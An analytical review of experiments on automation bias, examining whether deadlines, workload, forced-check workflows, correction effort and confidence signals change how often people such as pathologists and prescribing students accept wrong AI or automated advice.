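Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of a deadline on 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, a routine task that pathologists usually do by eye because counting takes too long. Laboratories need the figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, which can miss a mutation if there is too little.

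All participants first judged 20 images without help. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. They also measured how far each estimate was from the true figure, in percentage points.

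| | No limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the person's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The last two rows come from a statistical model that predicts each person's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's.

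Wrong advice overturned right judgments equally often with and without the deadline, but 19 cases are too few to rule out a difference. In a rough calculation that treats the judgments as independent, the deadline could have raised or lowered the rate by up to about four percentage points, for example from 7% to 11%. If people had fewer right answers to begin with under the deadline, an unchanged count could also mean that each right answer was more likely to be overturned.

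Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, because the average error in the overturned cases was 8.4 points larger with the deadline. This is weak evidence, since the errors varied widely within each set of 19. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 21 points. It is also uncertain how much a larger error matters in practice. If a laboratory uses a 25% threshold, an estimate on the wrong side of it leads to the same mistake whether it is off by 19 points or 28. A larger error would matter more if the laboratory were choosing between tests with different thresholds.

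The evidence that people gave the AI more weight looks stronger. Besides the model, Rosbach and colleagues used a reliance score from 0 to 1, and its average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the deadline, a statistically significant difference. However, people made a new estimate for each image after two weeks, and their estimates would have changed somewhat even without the AI. Someone who first estimates 40%, then ignores an AI estimate of 60% and happens to answer 45%, scores 0.25 instead of 0. If a deadline makes estimates more erratic, it could raise the score without anyone relying on the AI more.

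The model has a similar problem. A hurried first estimate predicts the person's next estimate of the same image less well, so the model gives it less weight and gives more to the AI's estimate, which is also related to the true figure. Some of the shift from 0.41 to 0.48 may therefore reflect worse first estimates. A comparison group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how much.

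Such a group would also have helped show whether practice explains some of the improvement in the second round, since everyone worked without the AI first. People who had the AI and a deadline were off by 12.2 points on average, compared with 13.6 when they had neither, so relying on the AI more when time is short may have been reasonable overall. But judged by the 25% threshold, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Across both time conditions, wrong advice led people to abandon 38 right judgments, while right advice led them to correct 29 wrong ones.

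Two earlier papers do not add independent support. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) is a shorter account of the same experiment, with the same 19 cases in each condition. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which is about confirmation bias, reports an almost identical rise in reliance, from 0.49 to 0.55, apparently from the same 560 judgments.

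Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from having many cases rather than from a countdown. A pathologist with a long list can spend two minutes on a difficult image and hurry through an easy one, which the countdown did not allow.

### Why other experiments disagree

Shorter deadlines usually make people less accurate. Whether they also make people accept more wrong advice seems to depend on how good the advice is, how long a proper check takes and which part of the decision the deadline cuts short.

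The clearest reports of greater reliance come from Rice and colleagues, who had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People under time pressure followed the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. People with plenty of time tended to overrule even the reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. A deadline can thus reduce under-reliance, an effect researchers would miss if they looked only at wrong advice.

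Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no such increase. Their 45 participants looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags and had five or ten seconds per image. For half the bags, a red or green signal showed whether an aid had detected a threat. Participants could see the image only through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag the participants had searched.

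Participants were right about 90.4% of the bags with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. They searched less of the image before clearing a bag that contained no weapon when they had the shorter limit, and also when they had the aid. But the shorter limit did not detectably increase the aid's effect on their searching or accuracy, so there was no sign that people in a hurry depended on it more.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that Rice's deadlines were much stricter and may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. The quality of the advice also differed. The luggage aid was right 85% of the time, less often than participants working without it (88%), so people had little reason to defer to it. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a later experiment with simulated medical images, Rieger and Manzey again found that people searched less under time pressure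 and when they had an aid. This time, the aid was highly reliable and offset the harm from the deadline. Checking less does little harm when the advice is good, but it makes people more likely to miss the aid's rare errors.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, studied how people handle such errors. They showed 129 online participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether the photographs showed the same person, then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. They could take as long as they liked to respond, but the photographs did not reappear.

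People changed their answer for 17.7% of the pairs of faces they saw for two seconds and 14.8% of those they saw for ten. Much of this difference arose because people made more mistakes after two seconds, and so disagreed with the system more often. By a rough calculation from the published accuracy figures, they deferred to the system in about 45% of disagreements after two seconds and 42% after ten. The title's claim that time pressure increases reliance is true of the number of changed answers, but people's willingness to defer seems to have changed much less.

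Wrong advice from the system reduced accuracy by 44% of the starting level with a two-second limit, 45% with a five-second limit and 31% with a ten-second limit. People may have been easier to mislead under the shorter limits, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues kept errors rare to make the system realistic, so each participant saw only two wrong answers at each time limit, which was too few to settle the question.

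Two reports on military personnel did not find that time pressure increases over-reliance. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a target, with or without an AI recommendation. The researchers expected more reliance under pressure but instead found a small drop in how responsible people felt, from 73.3 to 70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Feeling less responsible could lead someone to check less, but it is not a measure of reliance.

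*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on cadets and officers doing a similar drone task, tested reliance more directly by including obviously wrong recommendations. The AI made people more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but a shorter deadline did not increase this effect. Perhaps the errors were obvious enough to notice in a few seconds. If so, people followed the wrong recommendations for some reason other than lack of time, and a longer deadline would not have helped.

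A deadline should do more harm when errors take more work to find. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission and could accept or reject an automated recommendation. According to Salatino and colleagues, people with 12 seconds were worse at detecting wrong recommendations than people with 25. Participants had to compare several vehicles to check a recommendation, and 12 seconds may not have been enough.

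A 2022 luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey compared time limits of 4.5 and nine seconds for people working with or without an automated aid. When the aid's advice came before people inspected the bag, the shorter limit reduced accuracy in both groups. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only among people without the aid. Salatino and colleagues cite the study for the harm that time pressure does and add that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that time pressure reduces reliance on advice, but the accuracy findings do not establish this.

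*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) provides better evidence that a deadline can reduce reliance. The researchers varied how long people had to look at a problem and how long they had to make the final decision. People followed the AI's suggestions more often when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of viewing time depended on the task. People also tended to keep their first answers, so a short final stage may have given them too little time to reconsider.

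Differences in what the deadline limits could explain some of the conflicting results. A deadline that limits how long people see the evidence, as in the face-matching experiment, weakens their own judgment and leads them to change more answers. If the deadline instead limits how long they have to consider the advice, they may keep the answer they already had. Many experiments use a single countdown for both stages, so either effect could be stronger. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in their tasks and the quality of the advice.

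People under pressure may also hand work over to automation instead of accepting its advice. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied planners who matched missiles to missions with optional help from automation. The planners used the automation more often when time ran short, but their overall strategies did not change significantly. Asking for help more often is reasonable if the person still examines the result, so more frequent use alone does not show over-reliance.

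Chierici (2025), in *The Perils of Automation Bias*, cites Dudek and Schulte (2024) as showing that people copy wrong recommendations at alarming rates in time-sensitive decisions. Chierici also writes that people follow AI into errors 30% to 90% of the time. Even if these figures are right, a high rate under time pressure does not show that the pressure caused it.

### Whether more time reduces over-reliance

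There is little direct evidence that giving people more time reduces automation bias. Experiments have found that some tight deadlines make people worse at catching errors, but most compared one very short limit with another. Someone given ten seconds instead of five may finish a check they would otherwise have abandoned, but extending a ten-minute limit to 20 helps only if they would still be checking after ten minutes.

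The most favourable evidence for allowing more time comes from a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicted students' performance with help from an AI. As Rosbach and colleagues summarise it, people with less time stayed closer to the AI's prediction. People who knew more about the task found it easier to depart from it. This suggests that extra time is most useful to people who know how to check the AI's prediction.

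Other results are less encouraging. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with time limits, people with no limit followed wrong answers about as often as people given 30 seconds per puzzle. With 485 participants, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the experiment was much larger than most of the studies above. The physicians in Qazi's trial averaged more than 12 minutes per case and still did much worse when the advice contained errors, though the trial did not test whether more time would have helped.

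More time may even increase reliance. In Cao and colleagues' study, people followed the AI more when they had longer to reach a final decision. This would be an improvement if they were accepting good advice they would otherwise have ignored.

People also leave much of their time unused. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people comparing faces without time pressure took five or six seconds on average. They also cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds for processing a passenger at passport control. Officers have other things to do in that time, but a longer target would not necessarily lead them to look at the photograph for longer. In the luggage experiment, participants with ten seconds took about six and a half on average when they correctly cleared a safe bag. They still did better than participants with five seconds, but there is no reason to expect the same gain from raising the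 limit to 20 seconds.

Professionals may behave differently from volunteers, who usually want to finish. A radiologist who worries about missing a cancer may already want another minute with each scan. But having more time does not help the radiologist identify which scans need it, and a person who has looked at an image and agreed with the system may see no reason to keep looking.

An employer who cannot provide more time could shift existing time to the cases where the advice is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a doctor has 50 minutes for 100 cases, or 30 seconds each, and the system is wrong in ten of them. If the system reports low confidence in 20 cases, including eight of the ten errors, the doctor could spend 70 seconds on each of those 20 and 20 seconds on each of the other 80. The total would still be 50 minutes, but the doctor would have more than twice as long as before for eight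 of the ten errors.

Rastogi and colleagues also tested this approach by giving people more time when the AI was less confident. Combined with an explanation, the extra time helped people correct the AI's low-confidence mistakes. But the explanation may have helped by telling people that the AI's confidence was low, so the effect of the extra time alone is unclear.

Reallocating time also carries risks. In the example, two errors remain among the 80 cases that now get less attention, and a doctor who knows that a short slot means high confidence may stop checking those cases altogether. The approach works only if the system's confidence is a good guide to its errors. If the system reports high confidence in wrong answers, the doctor would spend less time on the cases that need more.

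The experiments above are also a poor guide to what would happen if an employer gave people more time permanently. They set limits for each item in short sessions, whereas a hospital would probably shorten a doctor's list and let the doctor decide how to use the extra time. The doctor might spend it on difficult cases, conversations with patients or overdue paperwork, all of which could be worthwhile without reducing automation bias.

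A hospital could test this by randomly assigning some shifts a shorter list of cases and recording how long doctors spend on the evidence for each case. Independent experts could then review a sample of cases from both kinds of shift to judge whether the advice was right, and see how often doctors accepted right and wrong advice. The trial would have to last months, because doctors may check carefully when their lists first get shorter and then return to their old pace.

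## Parallel tasks and mental workload

Shortening a doctor's list of cases may help even if the doctor spends no longer on each one, because the doctor has fewer other things to think about. People with no deadline can still fail to check a system's advice because they are attending to another task. Early research suggested that complacency depended on tasks competing for attention in this way. Later experiments, especially on prescribing, found that people over-relied on a system even when they had only one task and no time limit.

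### Monitoring a system alone and alongside other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the classic evidence that parallel tasks matter. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

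After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability varied.

These results support redesign, since people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. But the results don't show that people with three tasks lacked the capacity to monitor. Those with variable automation had the same steering and fuel tasks and caught far more failures, so better monitoring was possible under that workload. An airline also could not copy the single-task condition, because pilots have to fly the aircraft as well as watch its systems.

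Another approach is adaptive task allocation, which moves tasks between person and machine during the work, for instance by handing an automated task back to the person for a few minutes. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that this improved monitoring, both when a model determined the allocation and when the person's performance did. Handing a task back makes the person busier for a while, so reducing workload is not the only way to improve monitoring. People may also need regular practice at a task to keep paying attention to it.

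The difficulty of monitoring matters too. In a study by Bailey and Scerbo, described in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), people did worse when they watched raw numbers and had to remember the critical values than when they watched gauges with the danger zone marked.

### Over-reliance without a second task

Lyell and Coiera reviewed the literature from 1983 to 2015 and found that some single tasks produced automation bias, typically diagnoses that were complex to verify. The prevailing view in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had been that the bias occurred only when people had several tasks. Of the 890 papers they found, Lyell and Coiera kept 40, including six in healthcare. They included only studies in which people could have checked the automation and done the task by hand, and they rated how complex each task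 was to verify.

Verification complexity is how much a person has to look up, remember and compare to check whether advice is right. Checking a gauge with a marked danger zone takes only one comparison, but checking a prescription can take many. Suppose a patient needs three medicines and has three other relevant facts in their record, such as an allergy, a symptom and a test result. To check that the medicines are safe, a doctor has to make 12 comparisons: three between the medicines themselves and nine between each medicine and each fact. With eight medicines and nine facts, there are 100 comparisons (28 + 72). The doctor has less than three times as much information to read but more than eight times as many comparisons to make. An experienced doctor can skip most of the comparisons by knowing which combinations are dangerous, whereas a student may have to look those combinations up.

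An alert is much easier to check than the absence of one. If the system warns that a medicine is unsafe given the patient's allergy, the doctor can look up that medicine. If it gives no alert, the doctor may have to make all 100 comparisons to be sure the system has missed nothing.

The complexity of several tasks also seems to add up, so one difficult diagnosis might take as much attention as several simple monitoring tasks. This would explain why automation bias appears in both situations. Lyell and Coiera therefore suggest that remedies might focus on reducing cognitive load. But the studies they compared differed in many ways besides complexity, and few reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

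### Prescribing with correct, wrong and no alerts

In 2017, Lyell, Coiera and colleagues tested the idea more directly in an experiment. They asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine fictitious patients on a simulated system. Only one medicine on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient.

The system gave correct alerts for three patients, wrong alerts for three and no alerts for three. When it was wrong, it did not flag the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one instead. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and should always be checked against the reference.

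In each set of three patients, two needed three medicines and one needed eight. For one of the patients who needed three medicines, the researchers interrupted the student while the student was reading the reference. Before continuing, the student had to find and remember three pieces of information and use them to calculate a dose.

The table gives the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine. The row for interruptions leaves out students who did not trigger one.

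| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Increase with wrong alerts compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medicines | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 33.3 points |
| Three medicines with an interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 24.5 points |
| Eight medicines | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 26.7 points |

Wrong alerts also caused commission errors. Between 60% and 69% of students withheld the safe medicine that the system warned about, compared with 3% to 13% without alerts.

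The largest increase in the last column was for short lists without an interruption. If a heavy load made people depend on the alerts, the increases should have been larger for the interrupted students and the long lists. When the alerts were wrong, neither interruptions nor longer lists made a statistically significant difference to either kind of error.

The experiment does not rule out an effect of load. In a rough calculation that treats the results as independent, the increase in missed errors was 7 percentage points smaller with eight medicines than with three (95% confidence interval 23 points smaller to 10 points larger). Longer lists could therefore have made the bias worse by as much as ten points.

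Lyell and colleagues also suspect that their changes to the task were too mild. Partly completed orders stayed on the screen, so students could easily resume after an interruption. Without alerts, students missed nearly half the dangerous medicines even on short lists, and longer lists hardly raised that figure. However, Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners working without computer advice were less accurate on difficult cases, although difficulty had no effect on commission errors.

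Other experiments have found that task difficulty affects how people use automation. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classifying shapes were more likely to seek automated help on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. This may have been sensible if they were less sure of their own answers.

### Lower load among students who missed errors

In 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera published a second analysis of the prescribing experiment to test whether high cognitive load had caused the errors. They found the opposite for omission errors. As they explain in a third analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), students who missed the dangerous medicine had a significantly lower load than those who did not. They found no such difference for commission errors. The students found the longer lists significantly more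 demanding, so the experiment did raise their load, but their errors hardly changed.

In the third analysis, the researchers left out the patients with interruptions and examined how much students checked. The students had no time limit and no competing task, yet they did not open the drug reference for 35% of patients, and 11 of the 120 students never opened it.

Students checked less when they had alerts. When they used the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. Reading less was reasonable when the system had already found the error. The reduction with wrong alerts is more worrying, because the dangerous medicine was still on the list. Students were also less likely to open the page about that medicine with wrong alerts than with none.

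Students often missed the dangerous medicine even after opening the page that would have identified it. This happened to 46% of students with wrong alerts and 35% without alerts. Students who missed it had also spent slightly less of their time reading (25% compared with 28%). Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think reduced checking very likely caused errors. This is plausible, but more careful or knowledgeable students may have both read more and caught more errors.

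Students took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds to prescribe three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds to prescribe eight. When they used the reference, they spent about 34% of their time on it for short lists and 20% for long ones. That is roughly 55 seconds of reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or about 18 seconds per medicine on short lists and 8 seconds per medicine on long ones.

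Students therefore read for more than twice as long per medicine with the short lists, yet they missed about as many dangerous ones. One reason may be that they were about equally likely to open the dangerous medicine's page with either list. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera offer another explanation, that even three medicines may have been complex enough to produce the bias. If so, a hospital would have to reduce the load much further to see a benefit.

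### Overload and under-engagement

Overloaded people would check the advice if they could, but their work uses up their attention, so a lighter load should help them. Under-engaged people have attention to spare but don't use it, because the system seems to be doing the work. A lighter load might do nothing for them, or even make them less attentive by giving them less to do.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera favour under-engagement as the explanation. They describe people as cognitive misers, who prefer quick, adequate thinking to slower, more accurate thinking. This fits the low load among students who missed errors, but measured load alone cannot show whether the explanation is right, because load depends on what people do as well as on what the task demands.

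Suppose one doctor is overwhelmed by the 100 comparisons in the earlier example and gives up after ten. Another could manage all 100 but also stops at ten because they trust the system. Both may have a low load, because ten comparisons take little effort. Only the overwhelmed doctor would benefit from a shorter list of medicines, but measuring their load would not show which doctor that was.

Missing an error could also cause a low mental workload rather than result from it, because a student who notices a dangerous medicine has to put effort into confirming the problem and deciding what to do.

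Students who made errors without alerts also showed signs of low effort, though to a lesser extent. This cannot be due to the system, so some students may simply have wanted to finish.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. People who detected a defect in the agent's work tended to take longer and pause more often. But physiological measures varied widely between people and did not consistently distinguish good oversight from bad.

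An experiment's conditions can be more informative than a measure of mental workload. The prescribing students had no deadline and no competing task, so under-engagement explains their results better than overload does. A drug reference could still overwhelm a student with limited knowledge, but the students did not do better when they had fewer medicines to check.

*Looks Fine to Me* also reports a result that is hard to explain by overload. After the agent had visibly failed, people had to find a hidden defect in a later task. They resolved it in 12 of 24 cases when that task came immediately after the failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. A single correct task is unlikely to have exhausted anyone. It seems more likely that people were still able to check but stopped doing so once the agent seemed reliable again. The numbers are small, and the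 paper describes this evidence as only suggestive.

Some evidence suggests that overload harms performance. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined how well people resume a task when automation stops doing it. With the more highly automated system, people with a higher workload than other participants were less accurate after they took over. This conflicts with the common idea that a high degree of automation harms performance by leaving people with too little to do, although more engaged people did take over faster. These findings compare different people, and taking over a task is not the same as noticing wrong advice.

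A heavy workload might also stop people learning how reliable a system is. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking the system's performance and rely on their earlier impressions. If so, a system could get worse without busy staff noticing, even if they had judged it correctly at first. This is a conjecture, because the study's participants had only one task, classifying vessels.

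A heavier load does not always increase reliance, because reading and evaluating advice also takes effort. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research by You and colleagues in which people took less advice when it took more effort to process. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated content when their tasks required more complex thinking. If a hospital reduced its doctors' workloads, they might therefore follow more of a system's suggestions, good and bad.

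### Whether people would use the spare capacity

People who have less to do will not necessarily use their spare attention for checking. In *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, people were more willing to hand a visual tracking task to an algorithm when they could do a bonus task instead. They did not have to do both tasks at once, so they could have kept the tracking task without dividing their attention. This suggests that people use automation partly to make room for other work, so if an employer removes one competing task, they may take up another. However, handing over a task is different from accepting wrong advice.

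In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), eight participants also wanted to do other things while an AI agent operated a computer for them, largely because it was slow. Even without other tasks, participants and the agent often got the result wrong together. They failed at one of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts at a second task and ten of 12 at a third. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. This participant had already seen the problem, so fewer distractions would not have helped.

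Hospital prescribers face a different kind of load from the students in the 2017 experiment. The simulated system gave at most a few alerts per patient, and students rarely overrode a correct one. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians in practice override more than 90% of drug interaction alerts. It attributes their alert fatigue partly to the number of alerts and how specific they are. Removing irrelevant alerts would reduce the load and give clinicians a better reason to read the rest.

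Clinicians who dismiss most alerts may still over-rely on the system by assuming that a prescription is safe when no alert appears. Prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* described both distracting alerts and the potential for over-reliance. Showing fewer alerts could reduce distraction but worsen over-reliance, since a system that rarely gives a false alarm may seem less likely to miss a real danger.

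The 2026 review also identifies nurses' workload as a major influence on how well decision support works in practice. This is a good reason to take staffing seriously, but it is not evidence that a lighter workload would make nurses check more, because wards with lighter workloads may also have more experienced staff or better computer systems.

Before paying for smaller caseloads, a hospital could use its existing records to compare how often the same doctors open the relevant test results or drug information on busy and quiet shifts, for similar patients and with the same system. It would have to compare shifts at the same time of day, because quiet shifts often fall at night, when doctors are tired. If doctors check much more on quiet shifts, they may be overloaded on busy ones, and a trial of smaller caseloads would be worthwhile. If they check equally little on both, reducing the caseload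 is unlikely to be enough.

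## Workflows that prompt or force a check

People who have attention to spare but don't use it may not check more when their caseload shrinks. An employer can instead change how they receive automated advice, for example by withholding it until they have recorded their own answer, or by marking the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. But forced checks can use up the effort that a lighter workload frees. A 30-second delay on each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes to a doctor's day. To limit the extra work, an employer could force a check only on doubtful cases, or let software decide the clearest cases and give people the rest.

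### Making people think before they accept advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

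Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away, in some cases with a note of its confidence when it was unsure. The rest used one of the forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

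| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found it when the AI was right (rough calculation) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rating of the system's complexity, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Wish to use the system often, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

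Forcing a check cut the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%. However, on meals where the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI, and forcing a check recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Based on the calculated row, this may be because people who had to think first also seem to have rejected more good suggestions, which were three times as common as bad ones. Forcing people to think first made them rely less on the AI, but every group would have done better by accepting every suggestion, since the AI found the right ingredient more often than they did.

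People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the designs that showed the advice immediately. They were also slightly less keen to use the forcing designs, though that difference was not significant. Across all the designs, people were best at resisting wrong advice when they used the ones they liked and trusted least. If a hospital let its doctors choose a design, they might therefore pick the one that protects patients least.

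Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking), but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the right ingredient rose by nearly the same amount in both halves of the sample, from 8% to 29% among participants with the higher need for cognition and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The gap was wider when participants also had to choose the best substitute. Participants with the higher need for cognition also liked forcing less than the others did.

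### Later tests of forcing

Forcing people to check has not always reduced automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can even make automation bias worse.

How well a check works may depend on the question people have to answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 participants writing tasks in which an AI set out a plan and then produced a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

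The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing cognitive load. Asking both questions did not help further and may have been worse than asking one. People thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to what worked, as in the meal experiment. The result suggests that a forced check need not be tiring if it directs people to something specific.

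There is little evidence that doctors make better decisions when they record an answer first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians worked through difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison with their own.

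Physicians who used the AI from the start averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82%. The adjusted difference of 3.0 percentage points was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher (1 to 16). That group also averaged less time per case (631 seconds compared with 688), but this difference was not significant.

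Answering first may still prevent over-reliance, because physicians in this study had few chances to benefit from resisting the AI's advice. The AI scored close to 90% alone, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. A workflow that makes people hold on to their first answer can do more harm than good with a system this accurate, but it might be worthwhile with a weaker one.

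In the trial, physicians who gave their own answers first then pasted them into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the system to analyse the case independently before considering those answers but, judging from the transcripts, it did not always do so. If the software adapts its advice to what the doctor has written, the doctor may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. A hospital that wants independent answers should withhold the doctor's answer from the system until the system has produced its own.

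### When rejecting advice takes more work

A workflow can also discourage checking by accident. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this in an experiment with 2,784 online participants. The task was annotation, in which people review labels or values an AI has suggested for a dataset. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

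Half the participants could reject a suggested figure with a click, while the rest also had to enter the correct one. Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions and missed more of the wrong ones. This is what we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

The requirement increased over-reliance, but it also reduced under-reliance by making people less likely to reject correct figures. Perhaps some people who suspected an error looked for the right value, found that it matched the suggestion and withdrew their objection. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics.

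More than half of the scored suggestions contained errors, a much higher share than in most real systems. If nearly all the suggestions had been correct, preventing false corrections would have mattered more for overall accuracy.

An employer could remove the imbalance by asking people to enter the value themselves even when they agree with the suggestion. Accepting would then take as much work as rejecting, but every case would take longer. Beck and colleagues did not test this version.

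People also often lacked the knowledge to recognise an error, which no version of the form would have solved. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help. Starting with three wrong suggestions, which might have been expected to make people more careful, did not help either.

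### A confidence signal on each case

A signal that marks doubtful advice could show people which cases to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026, tested such a signal in a randomised trial. All 72 physicians had training in using AI, at least ten hours according to the trial's registration.

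Each physician judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group received a nudge, a change to how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide. It had two parts:

- Physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests.
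- Each recommendation came with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, with red for low confidence. The researchers calculated these from the average judgment of three language models from different families.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For comparison, inserted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the team's earlier trial of AI-trained physicians.

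The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it does not show the effects on wrong and right advice separately. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it made physicians more suspicious and lowered their scores on right advice by five points, the gain on wrong advice was about 20. If it raised scores partly by reassuring physicians about right advice, the gain on wrong advice was less than 15. Only the separate figures would show how much the nudge reduced automation bias.

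The nudge combines awareness with a change to the workflow. The accuracy figure raises awareness, much as a general warning does. The traffic light also gives information, but it appears with each decision and shows where to look, so physicians do not have to remember a lesson or guess which recommendation is doubtful. Neither part gives physicians more time or fewer cases, and both still depend on physicians to act. The trial tested the two parts together, so it cannot show which one worked, though the traffic light seems more likely.

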